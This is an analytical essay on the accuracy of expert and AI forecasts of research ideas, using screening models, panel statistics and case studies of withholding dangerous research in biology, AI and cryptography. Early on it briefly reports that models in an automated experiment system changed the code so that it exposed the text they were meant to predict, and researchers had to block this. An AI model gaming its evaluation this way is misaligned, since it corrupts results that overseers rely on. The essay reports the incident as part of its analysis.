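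The typical idea performed much worse than the best one. On the math task, three models each proposed 500 ideas, and the ideas' average accuracy was between 44% and 47%, below the 48% of the method they were supposed to improve. An idea picked at random would probably have lowered accuracy, but the system could try hundreds and keep the best. The best idea replaced the standard training objective with a simpler one and carefully tuned its settings.

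The same ideas also fared differently depending on which model wrote the code. Of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for the math task, 84% produced a valid result when Claude implemented them and 42% when GPT-5 did. This supports the concern that some of the 43 ideas in the execution study might have done better or worse if someone else had implemented them.

Si and colleagues trained another model by rewarding it for ideas that produced good results. The average result improved on both tasks, but the best result did not. The ideas also became more cautious. On the training-time task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last.

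Automated tests can mislead as well. During early development, models several times changed the program in ways that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to block this. Si and colleagues also did not check whether the best ideas would work on larger models or other data.

Nobody asked experts to rate these ideas in advance, so the experiments don't show whether experts could have predicted which ones would work best. But a system like this could test expert judgment on many more ideas. If experts rated 500 ideas before the system ran them, the margin of error for a correlation near zero would be about 0.09, compared with 0.32 for the 43 ideas that people carried out by hand.

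## How many rare ideas a judge of given accuracy would catch

Whether a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 between ratings and results is useful depends on the decision the ratings will inform. A weak correlation can help a funder who wants somewhat better projects on average. It helps much less when someone is searching a large pool for a few exceptional ideas. We can estimate how much less with a simple model.

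### A model of screening

Suppose every idea has a true value, such as how far it would improve on existing methods, and a judged value, which is the experts' estimate. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at r:

judged value = r × true value + √(1 − r²) × noise

The targets are the top 1% of ideas by true value, and the judges flag the 10% they rate highest. In a pool of 10,000 ideas, 100 are targets and the judges flag 1,000. A miss is a target that the judges don't flag, and a false alarm is a flagged idea that isn't a target.

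On a bell curve, the top 1% starts at 2.326 and the top 10% at 1.282. The average target has a true value of 2.665, which is the height of the curve at 2.326 divided by the area beyond it (0.02665 / 0.01). Its judged value is therefore 2.665r on average. Targets differ little in true value (their variance is 0.097), so their judged values have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.903r²). If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, then

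share of targets caught ≈ Φ((2.665r − 1.282) / √(1 − 0.903r²))

For r = 0.2 this is Φ((0.533 − 1.282) / 0.982) = Φ(−0.76), or 22%. For r = 0.5 it is Φ(0.06), or 52%, and for r = 0.7 it is Φ(0.78), or 78%.

To catch 90% of the targets at r = 0.2, the judges would have to flag every idea with a judged value above 0.533 − 1.282 × 0.982 = −0.725, which is 77% of all ideas.

| Correlation r | Targets caught, out of 100 | False alarms among 1,000 flags | Share of all ideas to flag to catch 90 targets |
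|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 10 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 985 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 978 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 969 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 52 | 948 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 78 | 922 | 18% |

The upper rows are the most relevant to experts judging untried ideas, because the execution study's estimate for expected effectiveness was 0.11, with an interval reaching 0.41. The bottom row matches the accuracy of the best language model's forecasts of small machine-learning experiments, but that model could read the code.

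Most flags are false alarms at every level of accuracy, partly because there are ten times as many flags as targets, so even a perfect judge would raise 900 false alarms. Flagging fewer ideas helps only if the judge is good. A judge who flags just 100 ideas catches 27 targets at r = 0.7, 13 at r = 0.5 and 3 at r = 0.2.

Weak judgments are much more useful when successes are common. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests in Selection* (1939), by the psychologists Taylor and Russell, contains tables based on the same model for employers who use a test to choose among job applicants. Suppose half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the top 10% by test score. A test with a correlation of only 0.2 then raises the share of good hires from 50% to 64%. When only 1% of ideas are targets, the same correlation raises their share to 2.2%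 among flagged ideas. The relative improvement is larger, but 98% of the flags are still wrong.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this model to study drug discovery, where successes are also rare. Across much of the range they examined, increasing the correlation by 0.1 raised the share of true successes among the selected candidates more than screening ten times as many candidates did. The comparison is closer for our pool of ideas. At r = 0.2, cutting the flags from 1,000 to 100 raises the share of targets among them from 2.2% to 3.4%, but the judges then catch only 3 targets. If r rises to 0.3 and the judges keep all 1,000 flags, the share is 3.1% and they catch 31 targets.

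Another way to reduce false alarms is to keep only the ideas that pass several stages of review, but every stage also loses some targets. Scannell and Bosley calculated the effect when the top tenth of candidates are successes and each stage passes the top tenth. Finding each success required screening 14 candidates with one stage at a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two stages at 0.7, and 70 with three stages at 0.6.

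### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges' scores cancels some of the noise. If each judge's score correlates with the truth at r, and any two judges' scores correlate with each other at ρ, the average of n scores still has a covariance of r with the truth, but its variance falls from 1 to (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. Dividing the covariance by the new standard deviation gives

correlation of the average = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

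As n grows, this approaches r / √ρ but never exceeds it. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits Hogarth (1978) with working out the validity of averaged judgments this way. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) reports that a simple equation predicts the validity of averaged ratings extremely accurately.

Take r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, which is about how well single grant reviewers agree. Five judges reach 0.2 × √(5 / 2.2) = 0.30, and no number of judges can pass 0.2 / √0.3 = 0.37:

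| Judges | Correlation of their average | Targets caught, out of 100 | Correlation if judges shared no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 31 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 35 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 37 | 1.00 |

The ceiling comes from errors that the judges share. Each judge's score has a variance of 1, so if the correlation between judges is 0.3, 0.30 of that variance is common to all of them. Only r², or 0.04, reflects the idea's true value. The other 0.26, about seven eighths of the shared variance, is error that every judge makes in the same direction, for example because they all favour impressive mathematics. The remaining 0.70 is each judge's own error, which averaging shrinks towards zero. The average score of a very large panel therefore has a correlation of √(0.04 / 0.30), or 0.37, with the idea's true value.

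Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between experts depends most on how strongly their cues correlate with one another. Reviewers of an untried idea all read the same short description, so they have few separate cues. Finding judges who rely on different information can help more than adding judges. If ρ fell from 0.3 to 0.15 and r stayed at 0.2, five judges would reach a combined accuracy of 0.35, the same as twenty judges at a ρ of 0.3.

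The ceiling for the reviewers in the execution study is very uncertain. The estimates of 0.11 for the correlation of their averaged scores and 0.1 for one reviewer's reliability imply that a single reviewer's r was about 0.08. At that r, the average score of twenty reviewers would have a correlation of 0.20, and the ceiling would be 0.24. But if the true correlation for the averaged scores were 0.41, at the top of the interval, the figure for twenty reviewers would be about 0.74.

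Shared errors are a particular problem for panels of AI models. The fraction under the square root, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges equivalent to the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

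Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers on a standard test. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. All these questions had known answers, and models forecasting research might share more or fewer errors.

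Weaker judges can also make a human panel worse. Libby and Glass (2010), in *The Calculus of Committee Composition*, give the example of three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time and whose majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding judges who are right 70% of the time improves the panel, but adding judges who are right 60% of the time makes it less accurate than the original three unless at least 22 join.

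Libby and Glass recommend choosing the panel size that minimizes the total cost of judges and errors. In the pool of 10,000 ideas with ρ = 0.3, going from one judge per idea to five takes 40,000 more reviews and catches about 9 more targets. If each review takes 32 minutes, the time experts spent on the short proposals in the 2024 experiment, each extra target takes about 2,500 hours of work. Going from five judges to twenty takes about 19,000 hours per extra target.

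### Precise scores and accurate scores

Others have asked how many reviewers it takes to pin down a proposal's average score. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, used the standard formula for the size of a survey. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, and we want to be 95% sure that the average is within L of what all possible reviewers would give, then

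n = (1.96 × σ / L)²

If σ is 1 on the agency's five-point scale, estimating a score to within one point takes 4 reviewers, to within 0.1 takes 384, and to within 0.01 takes 38,416. The agency was using differences as small as 0.01 to decide which applications to fund. The value of σ came from students' ratings of ten proposals for short films, because nobody had collected enough independent reviews of real grant applications to estimate it.

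The calculation shows that differences of 0.01 between averages of four scores are meaningless, but a funder doesn't necessarily need 38,416 reviewers, because confusing a proposal that deserves 3.56 with one that deserves 3.57 does almost no harm. The formula also treats the average opinion of all reviewers as the proposal's true value. If reviewers share a prejudice, averaging more of their scores won't remove it.

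Snell (2015), *Menage a Quoi?*, arrived at a far smaller number of reviewers. A Canadian health research agency had nine reviewers independently score each of 100 fellowship applications, and Snell repeatedly drew random sets of those scores to simulate competitions. Each extra reviewer made decisions noticeably more consistent up to about five, after which the gains were small. Snell compared each set of reviewers with the same set plus one more, so two separate panels of five would agree less than these figures suggest. But the averaging formula supports a similar number, since with ρ = 0.3, five judges achieve 83% of the highest correlation that any number of judges could reach.

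### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

Flagging 10% of ideas was an arbitrary choice. The best share depends on how much worse it is to miss a target than to raise a false alarm. If an idea has a probability p of being a target, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, perhaps a day of someone's time, and a miss costs 50. Judges should then flag every idea with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. In the model, an idea with judged value j is a target with probability

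p = 1 − Φ((2.326 − r × j) / √(1 − r²))

At r = 0.2, this reaches 2% when j is 1.53, so the judges should flag the top 6.3%. Of the 10,000 ideas they would flag 630, catching 15.5 targets on average and missing 84.5, at a total cost of

50 × 84.5 + 614 = 4,839

Flagging nothing would cost 5,000, so the experts' work saves about 3%, not counting their pay. With the same costs, the best policy saves about 34% at r = 0.5 and 60% at r = 0.7.

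Other cost ratios lead to very different policies:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Share to flag at r = 0.2 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost none | 1% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% | 35% |

When judges are weak, the best share of ideas to flag depends mostly on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At r = 0.2, an idea that barely makes the top 1% of judged values has a 2.9% chance of being a target, and one that barely falls in the bottom 1% has a 0.2% chance. If a miss is less than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is therefore to flag fewer than 1% of ideas. If it is more than about 455 times as bad, the best policy is to flag over 99%. People who disagree about which ideas to flag may be disagreeing about how bad each error is, and better forecasts would not settle that.

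### Where the model may be wrong

The model assumes that judges are as accurate about extreme ideas as about others. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. Extreme ideas could be easier to recognize than the correlation suggests if their importance is obvious from the description, or harder if they are extreme because they contradict what experts believe.

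The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers a partial test of the bell-curve assumption. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of about 0.58. With bell curves, that correlation predicts about 7 shared choices among the top 3% of papers, but the committees shared only 3. Agreement about extreme papers may be lower than the overall correlation implies, though chance or the subjective choice of papers for talks could also explain the gap.

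An overall correlation is also very weak evidence of how well judges spot the top 1%, because so few ideas are in it. Judges at r = 0.2 catch 22% of targets. If 30% of the targets had some feature that made every expert flag them, the judges would catch about 45% of targets, but the correlation across all ideas would rise only to about 0.21. If their scores for targets were instead pure noise, they would catch 10%, and the correlation would fall only to about 0.19. No study of untried ideas is nearly precise enough to distinguish 0.19 from 0.21. The 43 ideas in the execution study would contain, on average, less than one idea from the top 1%.

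In the model, judges are also equally accurate about every idea and must rule on all of them. Real experts can sometimes tell which results they can predict, as the physicists, chemists and biologists in SciPredict could to some extent. Suppose the judges' scores correlate with the truth at 0.7 for a quarter of the ideas and at zero for the rest, which gives an overall correlation of 0.175. Judges whose correlation was 0.175 for every idea would flag 1,000 ideas and catch 20 targets, with 980 false alarms. Judges who know which quarter they understand can flag the top tenth of those 2,500 ideas and decline to judge the others. They would also catch 20 targets, but with only 230 false alarms.

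In this example, 75 of the 100 targets are among the 7,500 ideas that the judges passed on, and only another method, such as a small experiment, could find them. In practice, the proportion could be higher if experts pass on exceptional ideas more often than on ordinary ones.

Snell similarly recommends deciding the clear cases early when reviewing grants and focusing further review on the middle. But which cases were clear depended on how many applications could win. When half could win, some applications succeeded in at least 95% of the simulated competitions and others almost never did. When only 5% or 15% could win, the reviewers still consistently rejected most applications, but no application won consistently.

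## Letting experts decide which AI ideas are too dangerous to share

An AI laboratory could try to keep dangerous ideas from spreading by having experts read every idea before its authors share it. Harmful ideas would then be the rare targets in the screening model. Besides judging whether an idea would work, the experts would have to judge whether it would do serious harm if it did, and whether somebody else would soon find it anyway.

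### Three judgments in one decision

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some are data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others are idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk even without detailed instructions. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a dangerous possibility, even one already known. An untried AI method is closest to an idea hazard, because its description contains no code or trained model, but a capable team might be able to produce both.

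Suppose an expert thinks an idea has a 20% chance of working, a 10% chance of enabling serious harm if it works, and a 50% chance of staying unknown elsewhere long enough for secrecy to matter. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance that withholding the idea would prevent serious harm. Withholding it is then worthwhile if that harm would be at least 99 times as bad as holding back an idea needlessly. If all three estimates are double the true values, the chance is only 0.125%, and the harm would have to be about 800 times as bad. If all three are half the true values, the chance is 8%, and the harm would have to be only 11.5 times as bad.

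The research on forecasting is mainly relevant to the 20%. Estimates of harm have no comparable track record, because serious misuse of a published idea is rare and hard to trace to its source. Forecasts of rediscovery are easier to check, since a lab that withholds an idea can see when someone else publishes it.

The ideas that experts most easily recognize as promising are likely to occur to other experts too, so withholding them may gain little time. Reviewers are likely to see little danger in ideas that look unpromising to nearly everyone and approve them for publication, even though these may be the ideas that would stay secret longest if withheld.

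An idea can also do harm without working, because a failed attempt can still show others what to try next. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) point out in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* that a project may create risks merely by spreading certain ideas, whether or not it achieves its goal.

### Ten holders of the same idea

When several people have the same dangerous idea, the least cautious of them may decide whether it gets shared. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the group will take the action too often, because only one member needs to overestimate its benefits.

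Suppose ten laboratories hold an idea that would do harm if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

With five laboratories it would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%. The laboratories' errors probably overlap, since their staff have similar training and read the same papers. If the errors follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, the chance for ten laboratories falls to about 50%. A rule that six of the ten must agree before anyone publishes helps much more:

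| Who can release the harmful idea | Chance of release, independent errors | Chance of release, errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 65% | 50% |
| Six of the ten together | 0.01% | 1.5% |

An EA Forum entry lists three remedies: a group decision procedure, deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to the others. All three require the people who have the idea to know about one another, which is difficult when each is keeping it secret.

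Giving every laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem. If the idea is beneficial and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block it 65% of the time. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly support a norm of conformity. People who acted against the prevailing view have often done good.

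The example also depends on how the ten laboratories got the idea. If each found it separately, an eleventh will probably find it soon, so even if all ten withheld it, they would only delay its release. If they all learned it from one source, withholding it could delay its release for much longer.

### How far reviewers agree about dangerous research

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers with reviewing research for possible misuse. US policy uses the term "dual use research of concern" for life sciences research that someone could easily misuse to do serious harm. Institutions covered by the policy must have a group of at least five people review such projects.

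Greene and colleagues tested how much reviewers agree. They used four real projects from an international student competition in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, each described in a packet of four to eight pages. Eighteen experienced reviewers and 49 students rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5 and said which of eight precautions each project needed, from extra training to stopping the work altogether. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project.

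For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings spanned four of the five points on the scale. Experts' ratings varied as much as students' did. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be dual use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

Two experts who had reviewed the same project agreed on 60% of the precautions, which is barely better than chance. Experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or 30%, and two people who each endorsed 30% at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). The corresponding kappa is about 0.05, lower than the 0.11 for the two NeurIPS committees that flagged papers for ethics review.

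Experts agreed more often, 81% of the time, on whether to modify or stop a project. But they seldom wanted to do either, and two people who each endorsed such a step at random 11% of the time would agree just as often.

Disagreement like this makes the outcome depend on who sits on the committee. Two of eight experts wanted to stop one of the projects. Greene and colleagues calculated that a committee of five, drawn from a population of experts split the same way, would have a 24% chance of containing nobody who wanted to stop it. The chance was 51% for another project that one of eight experts wanted to stop.

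These figures probably overstate how much experts disagree in ordinary reviews. Greene and colleagues chose projects that had already raised concern, while the competition's rules excluded the most obviously dangerous work, so most of the cases were borderline. The experts also worked alone and could not question the researchers. Discussion would probably make committee members agree more with each other, though among grant reviewers it has not made separate committees agree more.

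On average, the experts rated the projects as less risky and less beneficial than the students did. Greene and colleagues suggest that experts may have seen promising ideas fail more often. If so, a risk rating partly reflects whether the reviewer expects the project to work, and two reviewers could give the same rating for different reasons. Separate estimates of success and harm would show where they differ.

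Experts also disagree about the wider threat. Boddie and colleagues surveyed 59 experts on bioweapons and the misuse of research and found a wide range of opinions, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*. None of this research measured the experts' accuracy, because nobody knows which of the projects, if any, would have led to harm.

### Bird flu, a research institute and GPT-2

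The best-known decision to withhold research concerned H5N1 bird flu. In late 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered two papers about versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and recommended against publishing the experiments in detail. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the board feared that the details would help someone develop similar viruses for harmful purposes.

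In March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation. All its voting members now supported publishing one of the papers in full, and 12 of 18 supported publishing the other. Both papers appeared within three months. The board was judging revised papers and had new information about the risks and benefits, so the reversal doesn't prove that its first judgment was careless. But even with the same evidence in front of them, two members chosen at random would have voted the same way on the second paper only 53% of the time.

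The board had to judge what other people would do with the results. It didn't have to predict whether the experiments would work, because they were already complete. One of the lead researchers had described the main finding at a conference before the board gave its advice, so the results were no longer fully secret.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced a general policy of keeping most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. The institute worried that some of its work might speed up AI development in general. It also hoped that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

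Two years later the institute said that the research program behind the policy had largely failed. If the withheld ideas didn't work, most of them probably weren't as technically dangerous as the institute had feared. Some may still have been worth hiding, and some might have worked if outsiders could have corrected them. Nobody outside the institute can tell, because the ideas stayed private.

OpenAI published the main idea behind GPT-2 immediately, although the model's 2019 release is often counted as a case of withheld research. GPT-2 was a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. In February, OpenAI published a paper about it and released a small version, but held back the largest trained model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It then released larger versions in stages and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

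In August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model had therefore delayed public access by about six months. The alarm may have been false, or the delay may have helped people prepare, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

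OpenAI still uses staged release. In September 2026 it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A company can measure what a finished model does before deciding who may use it, which isn't possible for someone who has only a description of an untried training method.

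### Proved results and uncertain consequences

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that secures digital messages and payments. The companies already had the results, so experts mainly had to judge the consequences. The companies published some attacks and withheld others.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. It is much easier to determine whether anyone relies on a scheme today, which is mostly a question of fact, than to predict whether an idea will someday do harm.

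On November 16, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of results on lattices, and it published the results two weeks later. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

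CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the main result, an attack that requires a large quantum computer, does not threaten the current US standards. The attack would need vastly more computation to break them than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The result matters because, when the standards are scaled up in a certain way, the computation needed grows more slowly than experts had expected. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the current standards, because that depended on ideas nobody had tried yet.

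Anthropic and OpenAI treated another set of discoveries differently. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company's researchers had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. These flaws are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the new US standards. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they would finish moving their systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

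Official descriptions of the danger varied. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, but the first description would lead a reader to act more urgently.

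The government also tried to control further research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether every company paused.

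A decision to pause research, unlike a decision to withhold a result, depends partly on whether untried work would succeed. Experts often get that kind of forecast wrong. VandeHei reports, for example, that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A pause is easier to defend when several teams report faster progress than they expected, because officials then have recent results to go on.

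*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that people trust cryptographic systems because those systems have survived open attempts to break them. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out the research that Americans could not.

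One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, secrecy helps only briefly. But 90 days could still be valuable if organizations use them to replace vulnerable encryption rather than wait for proof that the danger is real.

A warning can also reveal sensitive information. The companies named no affected algorithm, but rivals could learn from their statement that there was something to find and that AI models had found it. Google and Mozilla responded to the government's announcement by speeding up their moves to stronger encryption, as officials wanted. Defenders could not have acted on a danger that nobody mentioned, so in this case protection required accepting some attention hazard.

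### Withhold, publish or sort

People who favor withholding by default argue that a laboratory can publish a withheld idea later but can't take back one it has already published. If experts overlook most of the dangerous ideas, any policy that requires a specific objection before withholding will allow most of those ideas to be published.

Low accuracy justifies withholding nearly everything only when the dangerous ideas would do very great harm. In the screening model, with judges whose estimates correlate with the truth at 0.2, withholding nearly everything is best if sharing a dangerous idea does more than about 455 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. That calculation treats every withheld harmless idea as an equal loss, but each further loss would probably be more harmful as the policy became stricter. Losing one harmless idea in a hundred would have little effect on other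 researchers, while losing 99 would leave them with almost nothing to build on or check.

Publishing by default has different advantages. Most of the ideas that weak judges flag are harmless or don't work, and some would help people make AI safer. Safety researchers also need to know about a method before they can study its dangers. Secrecy also reduces the chance that someone will catch an error. At NeurIPS, one committee sometimes found a mistake that the other had missed, but an idea that only one team sees gets no second reading. A blog post on cryptography, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that with AI-generated results, anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, but a subtler result often needs human experts to check that the formal statement means what its authors think it means.

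However, dangerous ideas may exist even when experts fail to identify them, and publishing everything would release those too. Anyone who defends publishing everything has to argue that the dangerous ideas would do limited harm, that others would soon publish them anyway, or that openness helps defenders more than attackers. The last argument is strong in cryptography, where people can replace a weak algorithm once they know about it. It is weaker for a method that would let anyone train a dangerous AI system cheaply, because there may be nothing to repair.

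Tiered review is a compromise in which authors share most ideas immediately, a quick check sends a few to a specialist panel, and the panel withholds very few. This saves experts' time, but the panel never sees any idea the quick check lets through. At a correlation of 0.2, a check that refers a tenth of all ideas would miss 78 of every 100 it was meant to catch.

Supporters can reply that gatekeepers need only recognize the obvious cases, not rank every idea, and several findings suggest that people judge obvious cases better. Grant reviewers reject weak proposals more consistently than they choose among strong ones. The scientists in SciPredict were right about 76% of the results they considered very predictable, and AI safety researchers agreed with one another more often when both confidence and the difference in scores were high. Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects, so their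 results provide little evidence about clear ones.

This reply justifies stopping an idea when several experts independently and confidently see the same danger, but it gives much less reason to trust them when they see none. Agreeing that a proposal is weak is different from recognizing an exceptional one, and dangerous ideas are exceptional almost by definition. Experts' confidence was most useful for results that followed from earlier work, but a dangerous new idea may resemble nothing they have seen. Confidence can also mislead, as it did when cancer researchers forecast replications in their own field.

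Either default can be reasonable when accuracy is low, depending on the stakes, because neither requires experts to pick out the dangerous ideas one at a time. Case-by-case gatekeeping does require this, so low accuracy damages it most, unless experts can tell which cases they understand and the rest are handled another way.

### Rules by topic

A laboratory can avoid making many forecasts by setting rules for whole topics. Suppose a pool of 10,000 ideas contains 100 dangerous ones, and 95 of those fall within one topic of 500 ideas. Restricting that topic catches all 95 without anyone judging which ideas will work. Nineteen percent of the restricted ideas are dangerous, compared with 2.2% of those that judges flag at a correlation of 0.2.

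Adding expert judgment to such a rule may not help much. If the same judges released the 250 of the 500 ideas that they considered safest, those would include about 37 of the 95 targets, compared with about 48 if the 250 were chosen at random.

These numbers apply only if dangerous ideas cluster in a topic that people can name in advance. A list of restricted topics can miss some of them. None of Greene and colleagues' four projects would have required formal review under US policy, because none involved the listed organisms, toxins or experimental outcomes, yet some experts wanted to stop two of them. A broad rule catches more but also stops useful work. Examples include the White House's 2014 pause in funding for certain experiments that give viruses new abilities and the recent pause in AI-powered cryptography research. According to one of Reuters' sources, the cryptography pause brought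 leading American companies nearly to a standstill just when people were most worried about weaknesses in older algorithms.

Rules can also be based on cases where reviewers already agree. Reviewers recommended extra security in more than 80% of their assessments of one project, and Greene and colleagues suggest making that security the default for similar work unless researchers apply for an exemption. Reviewers could then spend their time on cases that no rule settles.

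### Restricted tests and delay

If the main uncertainty is whether an idea works, a laboratory can test it privately before deciding whether to share it. If only 20 of 100 flagged ideas work, accurate tests would clear most of the other 80 for sharing without anyone estimating their harm. Testing first is more practical in AI than in medicine because many AI experiments cost little and take only hours.

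A small test can't show that an idea is safe if its effect appears only at large scale, as happened with step-by-step reasoning in language models. CIRG's assessment describes a similar pattern in cryptography, where the new attack is worse than older ones at the sizes people use today but improves relative to them as the problem grows. Testers should therefore measure how an effect changes across several sizes, though this will still miss an effect that appears suddenly. Testing also creates working code, which is more dangerous to leak than a description, and gives more people a reason to talk about the idea.

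Delaying publication is useful when an idea is likely to come out eventually and people can prepare for it. In software security, researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. The right period depends on how quickly others will find the same thing. If there is a 20% chance each month that someone else publishes an idea, the chance that it is still private is 26% after six months (0.8⁶) and 7% after a year, so a laboratory's plan to keep it secret for five years would probably fail.

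Setting a fixed date for ending secrecy also protects against ideas staying secret only because nobody reconsiders them. But the date should depend on what defenders can do by then. Companies can replace encryption by a deadline, but nobody knows how long it would take to prepare for an AI system with a new and dangerous ability.

### Reviewers with a record

Reviewers would be easier to trust with these decisions if they had a record of accurate forecasts. A laboratory could ask each reviewer for separate probabilities that an idea will work, that it would enable a particular harm, and that someone else will publish it within a year. It could then test some of the ideas, track what others publish, and score the forecasts. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, past accuracy identified better forecasters among the students but was much less useful for choosing among experts.

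Such a record would need roughly 100 yes-or-no forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses. The laboratory must also test ideas that reviewers did not flag to learn about misses. In the screening model, with judges at a correlation of 0.2, a random sample of 300 unflagged ideas would contain only two or three targets. Scores for rediscovery would accumulate fastest, while scores for serious harm might never accumulate. A reviewer with an excellent record on rediscovery could still be poor at predicting serious harm.

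Adding reviewers also adds people who could leak the idea. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of leaking an idea they read, a panel of five will leak about 5% of the ideas it sees and a panel of twenty about 18%. Leaks do little harm when the panel is reviewing ordinary grants, but for a dangerous idea, the added risk of a leak may outweigh the accuracy gained by averaging more opinions.

### AI models as judges

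An AI model running on a laboratory's own computers can assess an idea without more people learning of it. It can review thousands of ideas in the same way, and researchers can test it on old ideas with known results. Models trained on past outcomes already predict the results of some small AI experiments better than chance, and the strongest now rival experts at choosing which experiments to run.

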